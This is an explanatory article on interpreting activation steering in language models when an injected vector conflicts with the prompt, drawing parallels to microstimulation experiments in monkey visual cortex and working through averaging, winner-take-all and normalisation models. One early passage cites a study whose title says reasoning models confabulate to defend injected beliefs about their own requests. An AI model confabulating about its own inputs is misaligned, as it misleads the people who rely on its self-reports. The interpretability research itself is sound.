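# Interpreting activation steering when the injected signal conflicts with the model's own

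## What it means for an injected signal to conflict with a natural one

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activity while it runs. Researchers use it to control models and to find out what a particular pattern of activity does. Neuroscientists similarly stimulate a small patch of cortex with electric current and watch how an animal's behaviour changes. In both fields, the result becomes harder to interpret when the artificial signal contradicts something the brain or model already represents.

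In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) had two monkeys watch a patch of moving dots and report the direction of motion by looking at a point on a surrounding ring. On some trials, they also passed current into the cortex. If the dots move right while the current drives neurons that respond best to upward motion, the monkey might look right, up, or somewhere in between.

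*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) created this kind of conflict in six language models by asking for a haiku on one topic and injecting an internal representation of another. The injected topic, such as quarks or antibiotics, never appeared in the prompt. The researchers then sorted the haikus into those about the requested topic, the injected topic, both or neither.

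The natural signal is what the brain or model represents because of its actual input, such as the rightward dots or the requested topic. The injected signal is activity that an experimenter adds or substitutes. The two conflict when each, acting alone, would produce a different response. A conflict experiment therefore needs to establish what each signal does by itself, which is difficult for the injected signal. A language model always has some prompt, so experimenters can at best choose a neutral one. In the brain, electrical current may behave differently without a matching visual stimulus than with one. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments in visual cortex, suggests that outside the primary visual area, current without a matching stimulus might fail to spread beyond the electrode's surroundings or might cause widespread inhibition.

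### Putting a signal in

The motion experiments mostly concern MT, the middle temporal area of visual cortex. A neuron in MT fires most for one direction of motion, its preferred direction, and progressively less for directions further away. This direction tuning is broad. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* (Liu and Wang, 2008) gives a typical width of about 90° at half the peak response. Rightward dots therefore activate a large population of neurons to different degrees, and the overall pattern of activity encodes the direction.

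Neurons in MT that prefer similar directions sit close together, so small currents through an electrode (microstimulation) can raise the firing of a cluster with roughly the same preferred direction. The resulting pattern probably differs from the one real upward motion would produce. In their computer simulation of such experiments, Liu and Wang assume that current activates a much narrower range of neurons than moving dots do and inhibits some of the others.

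In a transformer, the standard kind of language model, text passes through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Steering edits this vector. *VIAS* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model towards several values at once, gives the usual formula:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, analogous to the size of a stimulating current. A common way to compute v is to collect activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as responses that comply with some value and responses that do not, and subtract the mean activation of one set from that of the other.

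In the formula, the two signals add at the layer where the experimenter intervenes, and the original h is still present in the sum. If the model's answer looks like a compromise between the signals, or looks dominated by one of them, later computation must have produced that result. The same vector can also have different effects in different contexts because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect depends on the hidden state and on the layers that follow. With microstimulation of the brain, even how the signals combine at the site is uncertain. Liu and Wang also add the visual and electrical inputs in their simulation, but they describe this as a first-order approximation.

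Activation patching replaces an activation with one saved from another run, whereas steering adds to the existing activation. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining such methods to non-experts, illustrates patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, the saved activation carried enough information from the Eiffel Tower prompt to cause the shift. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one shows what restores a behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows what breaks it.

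Overwriting removes the natural signal at the patched location, so the injected signal can conflict only with copies of the natural signal at other positions or layers. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere, but it could also mean that later components compensated for the change.

### The possible outcomes

Much of the vocabulary for the outcomes of a conflict comes from work on natural signals. In *Vector Averaging for Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements Initiated by Two Moving Targets*, Lisberger and Ferrera (1997) showed monkeys two spots that moved at the same time for 150 milliseconds. One spot then vanished, and the monkey had to follow the other. The monkey could not know in advance which spot would remain, so its first eye movement showed how the brain combined the two motions.

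Suppose two equally strong signals indicate motion at 0° (right) and 90° (up), and each alone would produce a response of speed 1. As vectors, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Averaging means that the response on a single trial lies between the two signalled values, weighted by their strengths. With equal weights, the direction is 45°. The speed stays at 1 if the brain averages direction and speed separately. If it averages the vectors, which is Lisberger and Ferrera's definition, the result is half their sum, (0.5, 0.5), and the speed falls to 0.71.

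Vector summation does not divide the total, so the response is (1, 1), which also points to 45° but has a speed of 1.41. An experiment that records only direction therefore cannot distinguish summation from averaging here.

Under winner-take-all, each trial's response matches one signal or the other. The monkey's eyes move toward 0° on some trials and 90° on others, always at speed 1. If the two directions are equally common, the mean across trials is (0.5, 0.5), the same as the vector average, so you need single trials to distinguish winner-take-all from averaging. Lisberger and Ferrera therefore calculated how much weight each spot had in the eye movement on each trial. Vector averaging predicts weights that add up to 1, summation predicts a total of 2, and winner-take-all predicts a total of 1 with all of it on one spot. Across seven experiments on three monkeys, the mean total ranged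 from 0.67 to 1.17, and the difference between the weights clustered around zero with no sign of two separate peaks, which is good evidence of averaging within trials.

In a maximum-like outcome, the stronger signal sets the size of the response and the weaker adds nothing. The term describes the size of a response, whereas winner-take-all describes which value the subject reports. The literature does not always distinguish the two. In a review, Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which monkeys reported whether they had detected stimulation at either or both of two sites in V1, the primary visual cortex. When the sites were less than a millimetre apart, detection followed the sum of the two currents. At larger separations it followed the maximum of the two sites, which they call "winner-takes-all" competition. But the monkeys reported only whether they had detected something, not a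 direction or other value that one site could have determined, so the finding is about size.

If the weaker signal determines the response on some trials, the outcome is winner-take-all, but the response on those trials is only as large as that signal would produce alone. Using unequal signals makes this visible and distinguishes some predictions that are the same when the signals are equal. The last column below assumes that the rightward signal alone would produce speed 2 and the upward signal alone would produce speed 1, still with equal weights for averaging.

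| Outcome | Speeds 1 and 1 | Speeds 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging direction and speed separately | 45°, speed 1 | 45°, speed 1.5 |
| Averaging vectors | 45°, speed 0.71 | 27°, speed 1.12 |
| Vector summation | 45°, speed 1.41 | 27°, speed 2.24 |
| Winner-take-all | 0° or 90°, speed 1 | 0° at speed 2, or 90° at speed 1 |
| Maximum-like | speed 1, direction left open | speed 2, direction left open |

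The "stronger" signal, meaning the one with the larger effect on its own, may not have more influence in a conflict. When Lisberger and Ferrera paired a spot moving at 20° per second with one moving at 5° per second, one monkey gave more weight to the slow spot, even though the fast spot alone produced more than twice as much eye acceleration as the slow spot alone.

The angle between the two signals also matters. If they are only 10° apart, ordinary noise makes averaging and winner-take-all indistinguishable. Signals 180° apart cancel when added as vectors, and Lisberger and Ferrera excluded such pairs from their single-trial analysis because the weights had no unique solution.

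How a conflict appears to resolve also depends on the answers that the experiment allows. A monkey that answers by looking at a point on a ring can choose 45°, midway between right and up. If it could choose only between a target on the right and a target above, every trial would look like winner-take-all, whatever had happened in the brain. Haiku topics are harder to interpret because there is no agreed midpoint between a quark and a cellphone. A haiku about both contains two topics side by side, which is not what averaging means for directions. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asks for a separate answer about each signal. A model that takes images as well as text sees a picture while researchers inject a concept, and it must name both the object it saw and the injected "thought". The model could get both right, which a single look at the ring does not allow.

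### What an outcome might reveal

When an injected signal changes a response in a regular way, researchers may be tempted to draw four conclusions, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the site affects the behaviour. The others are that the site represents information in a certain way, that later processing reads it by a certain rule, and that the brain or model uses the site in this way when nobody intervenes.

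An effect on behaviour is the easiest to establish. Any of the outcomes above is enough if the response differs from trials without the injection and an unrelated injection does not have the same effect. This is already more than recording can establish. Cicmil and Krug note that some neurons might merely reflect information that later stages do not use, and Ruff and colleagues stress that being able to decode information from an area is little evidence of what the area contributes.

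Inferring a form of representation from an outcome is a larger step. Ruff and colleagues found that MT represented motion and expected reward separably, while the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a frontal area involved in decisions, combined them. An artificial network with the same arrangement predicted that stimulating MT would produce averaging and stimulating dlPFC would produce winner-take-all, and the monkeys' choices agreed. This result supports predicting the outcome from the representation. Inferring the representation from the outcome also requires that no other arrangement would give the same result, and Liu and Wang's simulation suggests that another could. Their single circuit produced averaging when the two directions were close, winner-take-all when they were far apart, and a mixture at intermediate angles. Language models present the same problem. *When Does Activation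 Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that steering vectors with equivalent effects on behaviour need not identify a unique internal representation.

The readout is the later processing that turns a representation into a response. Lisberger and Ferrera argue that the averaging probably happened after MT, because many of their pairs of spots fell on opposite sides of the visual field and so activated MT neurons in opposite hemispheres. But once a monkey had made a rapid eye movement to one of the spots, its tracking came close to winner-take-all. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, a colour cue could have a similar effect even before that movement, though this took an extra 30 to 50 milliseconds when the spots moved in nearly opposite directions. An outcome may therefore reveal the readout in one task at one moment, but not a permanent property of the area.

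Researchers usually most want to know how the brain or model uses a site without intervention, but this is the hardest thing to learn from a conflict experiment. Training can create an effect that was not there before. Cicmil and Krug report that monkeys, after thousands of practice trials, learned to detect weak currents in every visual area that researchers had tested in this way, including areas where they had not reliably noticed stimulation at first. This shows that the brain can learn to use signals from these areas, but it is much weaker evidence about which signals the brain was using before training.

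A prominent worry with language models is that an intervention creates an off-distribution activation, an internal state that ordinary inputs would not produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, lists this among the main risks of patching, along with the possibility that several circuits implement the same behaviour. It calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* applies a further check for steering, which compares the steering vector with the activation the model itself produces when its input calls for the target answer. If they differ, the vector may still control the behaviour, but this does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way.

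## What different mechanisms predict when two signals collide

Averaging, winner-take-all and the other outcomes can each result from more than one mechanism. When a task offers two possible targets, for example, people often reach for a point between them. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* discusses several explanations for these reaches. The brain may plan both movements and blend them, plan one movement towards an averaged location, or aim between the targets because that gives the best chance of success. The paper favours the first explanation, with the two plans competing, partly because reaches towards the middle also start later, which it argues the single-plan explanations cannot account for.

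A single mechanism can also produce different outcomes, depending on how strong the signals are, how far apart they are and which answers are available. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, and it is more informative to measure how the outcome changes as these conditions vary.

### Sums, averages and mixtures

Let s₁ and s₂ be the two signals, written as vectors whose lengths c₁ and c₂ are their strengths, and let r be the response. The simplest rules are:

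- Vector sum: r = s₁ + s₂.
- Vector average: r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.
- Selection of the strongest: r = s₁ if c₁ is larger than c₂, and r = s₂ otherwise.
- Trial-by-trial mixture: r = s₁ with probability p, and r = s₂ with probability 1 − p.

The mixture is winner-take-all with a random winner, so its mean over trials, ps₁ + (1 − p)s₂, again matches a vector average, here with w₁ = p. Changing the signal strengths does not distinguish the mixture from an average. If a larger current makes the injected direction win more often, the mean response moves smoothly towards that direction, as it would if the larger current increased the injected signal's weight in an average.

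The spread of the responses distinguishes a mixture of the two signals from an average of them. Suppose the signals indicate 0° and 90°, and reports based on either signal alone have a standard deviation of 10°. If half the reports follow each signal, their mean is 45° and their standard deviation is 46°, with almost no reports near 45°. If each report instead averages two independent estimates with the same scatter, the mean is still 45°, but the standard deviation is only 7°.

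Selection of the strongest is deterministic, but noise in the signals' strengths can make it look like a mixture. If two signals have average strengths of 1.2 and 1, and each varies independently between trials with a standard deviation of 0.3, the signal with the lower average will be stronger on about 32% of trials.

Recordings from neurons raise the same problem. Researchers have traditionally assumed that a cell shown two stimuli fires at a weighted average of its rates for each one alone. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* tested this on MT cells in rhesus monkeys, with both stimuli inside the part of the visual field the cell responds to. It found support for a mixture instead, with most cells responding mainly to one stimulus at a time. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018) propose a similar code in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous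 stimuli by switching between activity patterns*.

The arrangement of the stimuli seems to matter. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* found fluctuations of this kind in V1 when two striped patterns lay side by side, but not when they overlapped and presumably looked like one object. It is unclear which case microstimulation resembles, because the current adds activity without adding an object to the scene.

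Switching in neurons need not cause switching in behaviour. If a cell alternates between two signals within a trial, a later stage that adds up its spikes over the whole trial will receive roughly the average, and every response could fall between the two signals. Averaging neural activity over trials can also hide switching between trials. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, two monkeys saw two possible targets on opposite sides of a central point, and only later learned which one to reach for. The researchers concluded that dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, held a single plan. If that plan points left on half the trials and right on the others, the average over trials will look like two plans held at once.

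### Divisive normalisation

The rules above treat averaging and selection as different operations, but one circuit can do both. Divisive normalisation divides the response to each signal by a measure of the total input. Suppose signal i contributes cᵢⁿ, where the exponent n sets how steeply the contribution grows with strength. Shared inhibition then divides that contribution by the sum of all the contributions plus a constant:

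aᵢ = cᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σcⱼⁿ)

When the inputs are strong, σⁿ is negligible next to the sum. This leaves weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = cᵢⁿ / Σcⱼⁿ

Suppose one signal has strength 3 at 0° and another has strength 1 at 90°, and a later stage averages the two angles, weighting each by its signal's strength.

| Exponent n | Weight on the stronger signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 22.5° |
| 2 | 90% | 9° |
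| 4 | 98.8% | 1.1° |

With 10° of ordinary scatter, nobody could tell the last row from a winner-take-all circuit, which selects the stronger signal. The last row is still a weighted average, though, and a test with equally strong signals would reveal this. Each signal would then have a weight of 50% for any n, so the response would be 45° on every trial, while a winner-take-all circuit would produce some responses near 0° and others near 90°.

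The size of a combined response depends on how strong the inputs are relative to the constant σ, as well as on the rule. With n = 1 and σ = 10, two signals of strength 1 together produce 1.83 times the total response of one alone, which is close to summation. Two signals of strength 100 produce only 1.05 times the total response of one signal of that strength, which looks like taking the maximum.

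Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, found this range of behaviour in recordings from a grid of 100 electrodes in V1 of anaesthetised cats. They showed the cats two superimposed gratings, or striped patterns, with different orientations and varied the contrast of each separately. They described the population's response to the pair as a weighted sum of its responses to each grating alone.

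In one experiment, two gratings of 12% contrast each received a weight of 0.77, and the population activity peaked at both orientations. When the contrasts were 50% and 12%, the weights were 0.92 and 0.02, so the fainter grating almost vanished from the population response, although it produced a large response when shown alone. Across nine experiments, the weights for equal contrasts averaged 0.67, which lies between an average (0.5) and a sum (1).

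Busse and colleagues fitted all the contrast combinations with one normalisation formula:

R = r_max (c₁ⁿG₁ + c₂ⁿG₂) / (c₅₀ⁿ + c_rmsⁿ)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the contrasts, G₁ and G₂ are bell-shaped activity patterns centred on the two orientations, r_max sets the overall size, and c₅₀ corresponds to σ. The denominator uses c_rms = √(c₁² + c₂²), which measures total input slightly differently from the sum above. With the median n of 1.5, a 50% contrast contributes about 8.5 times as much as a 12% contrast.

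The formula reaches a fit quality of about 92% with five fitted parameters, compared with 94% for a model that fits separate weights for every contrast combination and needs 21. The same parameter values covered both equal summation and near winner-take-all, which is strong evidence that both can come from the same circuit. Signals from human V1, estimated from scalp electrodes, followed the formula with a similar exponent of 1.4.

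These results are about neural activity, and both signals were natural. The population activity had two peaks, rather than one at an orientation halfway between the gratings, and a later stage would have to turn those peaks into a response. Busse and colleagues simulated such a stage with a model MT neuron that takes a weighted sum of V1 activity. When the two gratings had contrasts of 75% and 25%, the model neuron responded mostly to the stronger one, and removing normalisation from V1 made this bias much smaller. Normalisation before the readout can therefore produce near winner-take-all behaviour, even if the readout only takes a weighted sum. Microstimulation current that enters after the normalising stage will not suppress the natural signal in this way.

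### A recurrent circuit that blends or selects

In a recurrent circuit, neurons feed activity back to one another, so the outcome develops over time. Liu and Wang built such a network from 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory model neurons. The excitatory neurons form a ring, ordered by preferred direction of motion. Neighbours excite each other strongly, while inhibition spreads across the whole ring. A single motion signal produces a bump of activity centred on its direction.

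This design handles both categorical choices and continuous reports. In the categorical task, the network receives input for two response targets in opposite directions, and then for the moving dots. Two bumps of activity form at the targets and compete until one suppresses the other. The network reached 82% correct when 6.85% of the dots moved together, almost the same as the 6.82% in the monkey data. The continuous task has no target inputs. The reported direction is the population vector, an average of the neurons' preferred directions weighted by their firing rates. The same readout works for the categorical task.

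The response format is therefore an input to this model. Two visible targets create two bumps before any motion arrives, which changes the circuit's state as well as the permitted answers.

In the conflict simulations, Liu and Wang fixed the electrically injected direction at 90° and varied the direction of the dots. They chose the inputs so that either signal alone would produce similar peak firing. When the directions were 70° apart, all the estimates fell between them in one roughly bell-shaped cluster. At 110°, most estimates lay near one signal or the other, with some in between. At 180°, the estimates formed two narrow clusters with nothing between them.

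The change results from how the neurons are connected. Two nearby signals excite many of the same neurons, and the neurons between them excite each other, so a single bump of activity grows in the middle. Distant signals activate separate groups that mostly inhibit each other, so small random differences grow until one group suppresses the other. At intermediate angles, the inhibition sometimes silences neither group, and both bumps persist.

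In one such trial, the answer depended on the readout. The dots moved towards 200°, the current favoured 90°, and two bumps of activity remained at the end. The population vector pointed to 174°, but picking the most active neuron would have given an answer close to 200° from the same activity.

The mixture of averaging and winner-take-all extends from 70° to 170°, but the balance shifts quickly toward winner-take-all. Liu and Wang counted a trial as averaging if the estimate was more than 10° from both signals. By that measure, averaging occurred on over 80% of trials at 80°, but on fewer than 10% beyond 100°.

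The simulation is only weak evidence that the monkey's brain works this way, because Liu and Wang adjusted its parameters to reproduce behaviour in both the categorical and the continuous task, including the effect of angle in the MT stimulation experiment they were modelling. They also weakened most of the connections and narrowed the spread of excitation when they moved from the categorical task to the continuous one. A better test is their prediction that quick responses to conflicting signals should tend towards averaging, while longer viewing should give one bump more opportunity to win.

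*Similarity Effect and Optimal Control of Multiple-Choice Decision Making* (Furman and Wang, 2008) uses a related ring network to choose among two, four or eight targets. It shows how a response format can hide intermediate states, although it does not simulate microstimulation. The standard readout calculates the population vector when one group of neurons reaches a threshold, then selects the nearest target. A stricter version accepts a target only if the vector points close enough to it. Performance fell slightly with the stricter version because on some trials the vector pointed too far from any target. The standard readout had assigned those trials to the nearest target.

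### How addition in a transformer can look like a switch

Transformers also normalise the residual stream, rescaling the vector to a standard size before each component reads it and again before the model produces its output. A small example shows what happens when an experimenter adds a conflicting signal before this rescaling.

Suppose the natural signal is a vector of length 10, and the injected signal is a vector of length α at a right angle to it. Their sum is (10, α), with length √(100 + α²). The model rescales this to length 1 and reads off a score, or logit, for each of two answers by multiplying the matching coordinate by a gain of 10. The injected answer leads by

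d = 10(α − 10) / √(100 + α²)

and the softmax, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The table also shows the result with a gain of 1. The last column returns to a gain of 10 and adds a third answer, whose score depends on how closely the vector points to the direction halfway between the two signals.

| α | Angle from the natural signal | Injected answer, gain 10 | Injected answer, gain 1 | Middle answer, if available |
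|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | under 0.01% | 27% | 5% |
| 8 | 39° | 17% | 46% | 87% |
| 10 | 45° | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 12 | 50° | 78% | 53% | 88% |
| 20 | 63° | 99% | 61% | 63% |

Between α = 8 and α = 12, the internal vector turns by less than 12°, but the probability of the injected answer rises from 17% to 78%. If the model always gives the most probable answer, its output switches abruptly to the injected answer at α = 10. Someone who saw only the answers might infer that the two signals compete inside the model and one suppresses the other, although the model has only added them.

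The high gain causes the switch, because with rescaling and a gain of 1 the probability hardly moves. Rescaling makes the switch slightly gentler. Without rescaling, a gain of 1 would keep the natural answer's starting score at 10, and the probabilities would be 12% at α = 8 and 88% at α = 12.

The last column shows that the same addition can also look like averaging. When a suitable middle answer exists, the model gives it most of the probability at every strength from 8 to 20. There may be such an answer between two numbers or two degrees of politeness, but there isn't one between the haiku topics.

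The middle answer becomes more probable and then less probable as the steering strength α grows. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern for most tokens in a simplified language model. The few tokens that the steering vector favours most keep gaining probability. The paper also reports both patterns in real models. The probability that a response expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, although strong steering sometimes produced strings of punctuation instead.

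They also proved that in a standard transformer, the output stops depending on the prompt as the steering strength α becomes very large. The residual stream carries the injected vector αv to the final layer. Later components add to it, but each normalises its input, so their additions stay bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation then shrinks everything except the direction of v towards zero. In the example above, the scores approach 0 for the natural answer and 10 for the injected one.

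The proof applies to any nonzero steering vector, including a random one. So if a very strong injection overrides the prompt, this is not evidence of how the model weighs the two concepts. Injection strengths near the crossover are more informative, provided the experimenter knows how strong each signal is there.

### Evidence from prompts and steering together

The example predicts that two conflicting signals can add internally and still produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a similar idea on the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They asked the model whether it would say various statements, after giving it up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered the model towards or away from that persona,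 and steering away conflicted with those answers.

They modelled the answers with the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a persona-matching answer divided by the probability of the alternative:

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−κ)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, and a, γ and κ are fitted constants. Steering and examples add separate terms to the log-odds. Because probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, the behaviour changes sharply where the terms cancel. If b is zero and the examples contribute +3, a steering contribution of −3 gives a probability of 50%, −2 gives 73%, and −4 gives 27%.

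The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. It also predicted how many examples would outweigh a given amount of steering. This is good evidence that these conflicts can be described by adding the two signals and passing the sum through an S-shaped curve, at least at moderate steering strengths. The relation broke down at larger strengths, and in some other models steering had no clear effect.

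The result is still about averages, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits these better than it fits the raw data. Answers to different questions could flip abruptly at different steering strengths, and the average would still be a smooth curve. The yes-or-no format also doesn't allow an intermediate answer.

### Separating angle from length

In the example, the answer depends only on the angle of the combined vector, because rescaling discards its length, or norm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested how far this holds in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments steered for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

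They trained simple classifiers to detect these concepts from the model's activations. Classifiers given only the activation's direction did about as well as those given the full vector, while those given only the norm stayed near chance. Ordinary steering also behaved very similarly, at every strength, to a version that restores the original norm after adding the vector. This agrees with the example, because restoring the norm leaves the angle unchanged.

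The norm did affect fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed angle from the concept direction and varied only their length. At their strongest setting, about 46° from the concept direction, a 20% increase in norm cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text). Performance on the steered concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. Another possible reason is that a given update added by a later layer turns a longer vector less. The two-answer example leaves out later layers, so it can predict which concept wins but not whether the text remains coherent.

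The study also shows why α alone is a poor measure of injection strength. In the example, an injection of length 10 gives the injected answer a 50% probability against a natural vector of length 10, but 1% against one of length 20 and 99% against one of length 5. Natural lengths of 9 and 11 give 68% and 34%. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary between models, layers and tokens, especially in Google's Gemma. At a fixed α, the model might therefore give the prompt's answer in some cases and the injected answer in others, which would look like random selection even if it applied the same rule each time.

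None of these steering tasks was designed to conflict with a known natural signal. The study supports the geometry of the example but does not confirm that this geometry fully explains real conflicts. Activations may have stable regions, within which small changes barely affect the output. Steering an activation across the edge of such a region would also look like a switch, but the cause would be different.

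### Measurements that separate the mechanisms

The table below compares what the mechanisms predict for direction reports. It assumes that the subject can report any direction and that the readout after normalisation takes an average.

| Mechanism | Single trials at equal strength | As one signal strengthens | As the angle grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector sum | One cluster midway | Cluster moves and the response keeps growing | Response shrinks |
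| Normalisation | One cluster midway | Cluster moves and the response levels off | Weights stay the same |
| Selection of the strongest | Two clusters, because of noise | That signal soon wins almost every trial | Clusters move apart |
| Trial-by-trial mixture | Two clusters | Clusters stay put and their proportions change | Clusters move apart |
| Recurrent competition | One cluster or two, depending on the angle | That signal dominates more often | One cluster splits into two |

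Single-trial distributions separate blending from selection most directly. When there are too few trials for a clear histogram, an index that Liu and Wang took from the original monkey experiment can help. It divides the share of reports that fall between the two signalled directions by 0.5. The index is 2 under pure averaging, because every report falls between the two directions, and 1 under winner-take-all, because ordinary scatter puts about half the reports on the inner side of the winning direction. In the simulated network, it levelled off at about 1.35 for intermediate angles. When the dots and current lasted two seconds instead of one, it fell below 1.15 at separations of 110° or more. An intermediate value is ambiguous on its own, since it could mean pure averaging on some trials or a slight pull towards the losing signal on all of them.

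What counts as a trial is less obvious in language models. If you ask the model in the example for 100 answers at α = 12, about 78 will match the injection and 22 the prompt. The internal vector is identical every time and only the final random draw differs, so this split is not evidence of a mixture. Reading the probabilities directly tells an experimenter more than sampling repeatedly. To find out whether the internal outcome varies, the experimenter has to change something before the final draw, such as the wording of the prompt.

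To measure strength curves, researchers need to vary both signals. Under the normalisation formula, the odds w₁/w₂ equal (c₁/c₂)ⁿ, so a plot of the log-odds of the weights against log(c₁/c₂) is a straight line with slope n. Doubling both signals is another useful test. In the transformer example, rescaling preserves the ratio of the signals, so the injected answer has a probability of 78% whether the natural and injected lengths are 10 and 12 or 20 and 24. Without rescaling, doubling the lengths raises the probability from 88% to 98%. In steering experiments, researchers would also need to report the angle and norm of the resulting activation, since the same α can produce different angles on different tokens.

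Changing the angle between the two signals tests for recurrent competition. Simple normalisation gives the same weights at 40° and 140° if the strengths stay the same, whereas Liu and Wang's network moves from one cluster to two. Varying the viewing time as well would make the test stronger. The test is harder to apply to language models, because a larger angle between two activation vectors need not mean that the concepts are further apart in any sense that matters for the answer.

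All these comparisons work best when the response is continuous, such as a number or a rating. If the task allows only two words, the model's probabilities still measure the balance between them on a continuous scale, but they can't show whether an intermediate answer would have been more likely than either. In the example at α = 10, the two original answers have a probability of 50% each when they are the only options, but when the middle answer is added, it takes 90%.

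## Stimulating motion-sensitive cortex while monkeys watch moving dots

Between 1990 and 2002, William Newsome and colleagues stimulated the motion-sensitive area MT while monkeys judged or followed visual motion. The monkeys first chose between two answers, then among several, and eventually could pick any direction on a ring. In one experiment, the monkeys tracked a moving target with their eyes instead. The experiments gave conflicting results about whether the brain averages the natural and injected signals. One possible reason is that the response format changed.

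### Two directions to choose from

Salzman, Britten and Newsome began the series with a two-choice task, reported in 1990 and 1992. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the design. A monkey kept its eyes on a central point while a patch of dots appeared for one or two seconds. Some of the dots moved together and the rest jumped about at random. When the dots disappeared, two lights came on. The monkey looked at one of them to report which of two opposite directions it had seen, and got a drink if it was correct.

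Before each test, the researchers determined which direction of motion the neurons near the electrode preferred and which part of the visual field they responded to. They put the dots in that part of the field and made the preferred direction one of the two answers. On a random half of the trials, they applied a current of 10 microamps for as long as the dots were visible. This current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip, which is roughly the size of a column of MT neurons that share a preferred direction.

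Monkeys chose the preferred direction more often when the current was on. To measure this effect, Newsome and colleagues plotted the proportion of preferred choices against the percentage of dots moving together, counting motion in the opposite direction as negative. The current shifted this S-shaped curve sideways. The size of the shift is the extra percentage of dots moving in the preferred direction that would have changed the choices by the same amount, which was 7.7% in one example and 20.1% in another.

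A logistic curve of this kind has a simple form:

log-odds of a preferred choice = b + kC + mS

Here C is the signed percentage of dots moving together, S is 1 when the current is on and 0 otherwise, and b is the monkey's bias. Turning on the current therefore has the same effect as changing C by m/k percentage points. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for steering and prompt examples has the same structure.

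Suppose an unbiased monkey answers correctly 82% of the time when 15% of the dots move together. The table shows how often it would choose the preferred direction.

| Motion of the dots | No current | Current worth 7.7% | Current worth 20.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% in the opposite direction | 18% | 32% | 63% |
| Random | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| 15% in the preferred direction | 82% | 91% | 97% |

The top row is a conflict. With the larger current, the monkey would usually report the opposite of the motion on the screen.

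The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those, the current shifted the monkey's choices towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. The effect shrank greatly or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that those neurons respond to. In one electrode track, two sites only 250 micrometres apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. A general disturbance of the monkey's vision or attention would not produce this pattern.

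This is strong evidence that signals in MT can change judgements of motion. Newsome and colleagues also found evidence that the brain uses MT for these judgements when nobody stimulates it. Small chemical lesions in MT increased the amount of motion a monkey needed to make these judgements by a factor of three to eight, but did not affect its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes. The monkey recovered within a week. After a complete lesion of MT on one side, another monkey had a smaller but permanent deficit, so other pathways can apparently do some of what MT does.

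### Why two choices cannot separate averaging from competition

When the dots move in the non-preferred direction, the natural and injected signals are 180° apart. Suppose the dots provide a leftward signal of strength 2 and the current provides a rightward signal of strength 3. Their vector sum is 1 to the right, their average is 0.5 to the right, and the stronger signal also points right, so all three rules give the same choice of light.

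More trials would not help distinguish summation, equal-weight averaging and selection of the strongest signal. The strengths may vary randomly from trial to trial, but the sum of two opposite signals always points the same way as the larger one, so all three rules would give the same direction on every trial and produce the same curve.

A mixture with fixed odds would flatten the curve as well as shift it. If the monkey followed the current on 30% of trials regardless of the dots, it would choose the preferred direction at least 30% of the time even against very strong opposing motion. A later paper, *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004), reports one site where the current shifted the curve by the equivalent of 38.7% of the dots but did not significantly change its slope. This result fits a shift better than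 a fixed mixture, but it does not distinguish averaging from a competition that the stronger signal wins.

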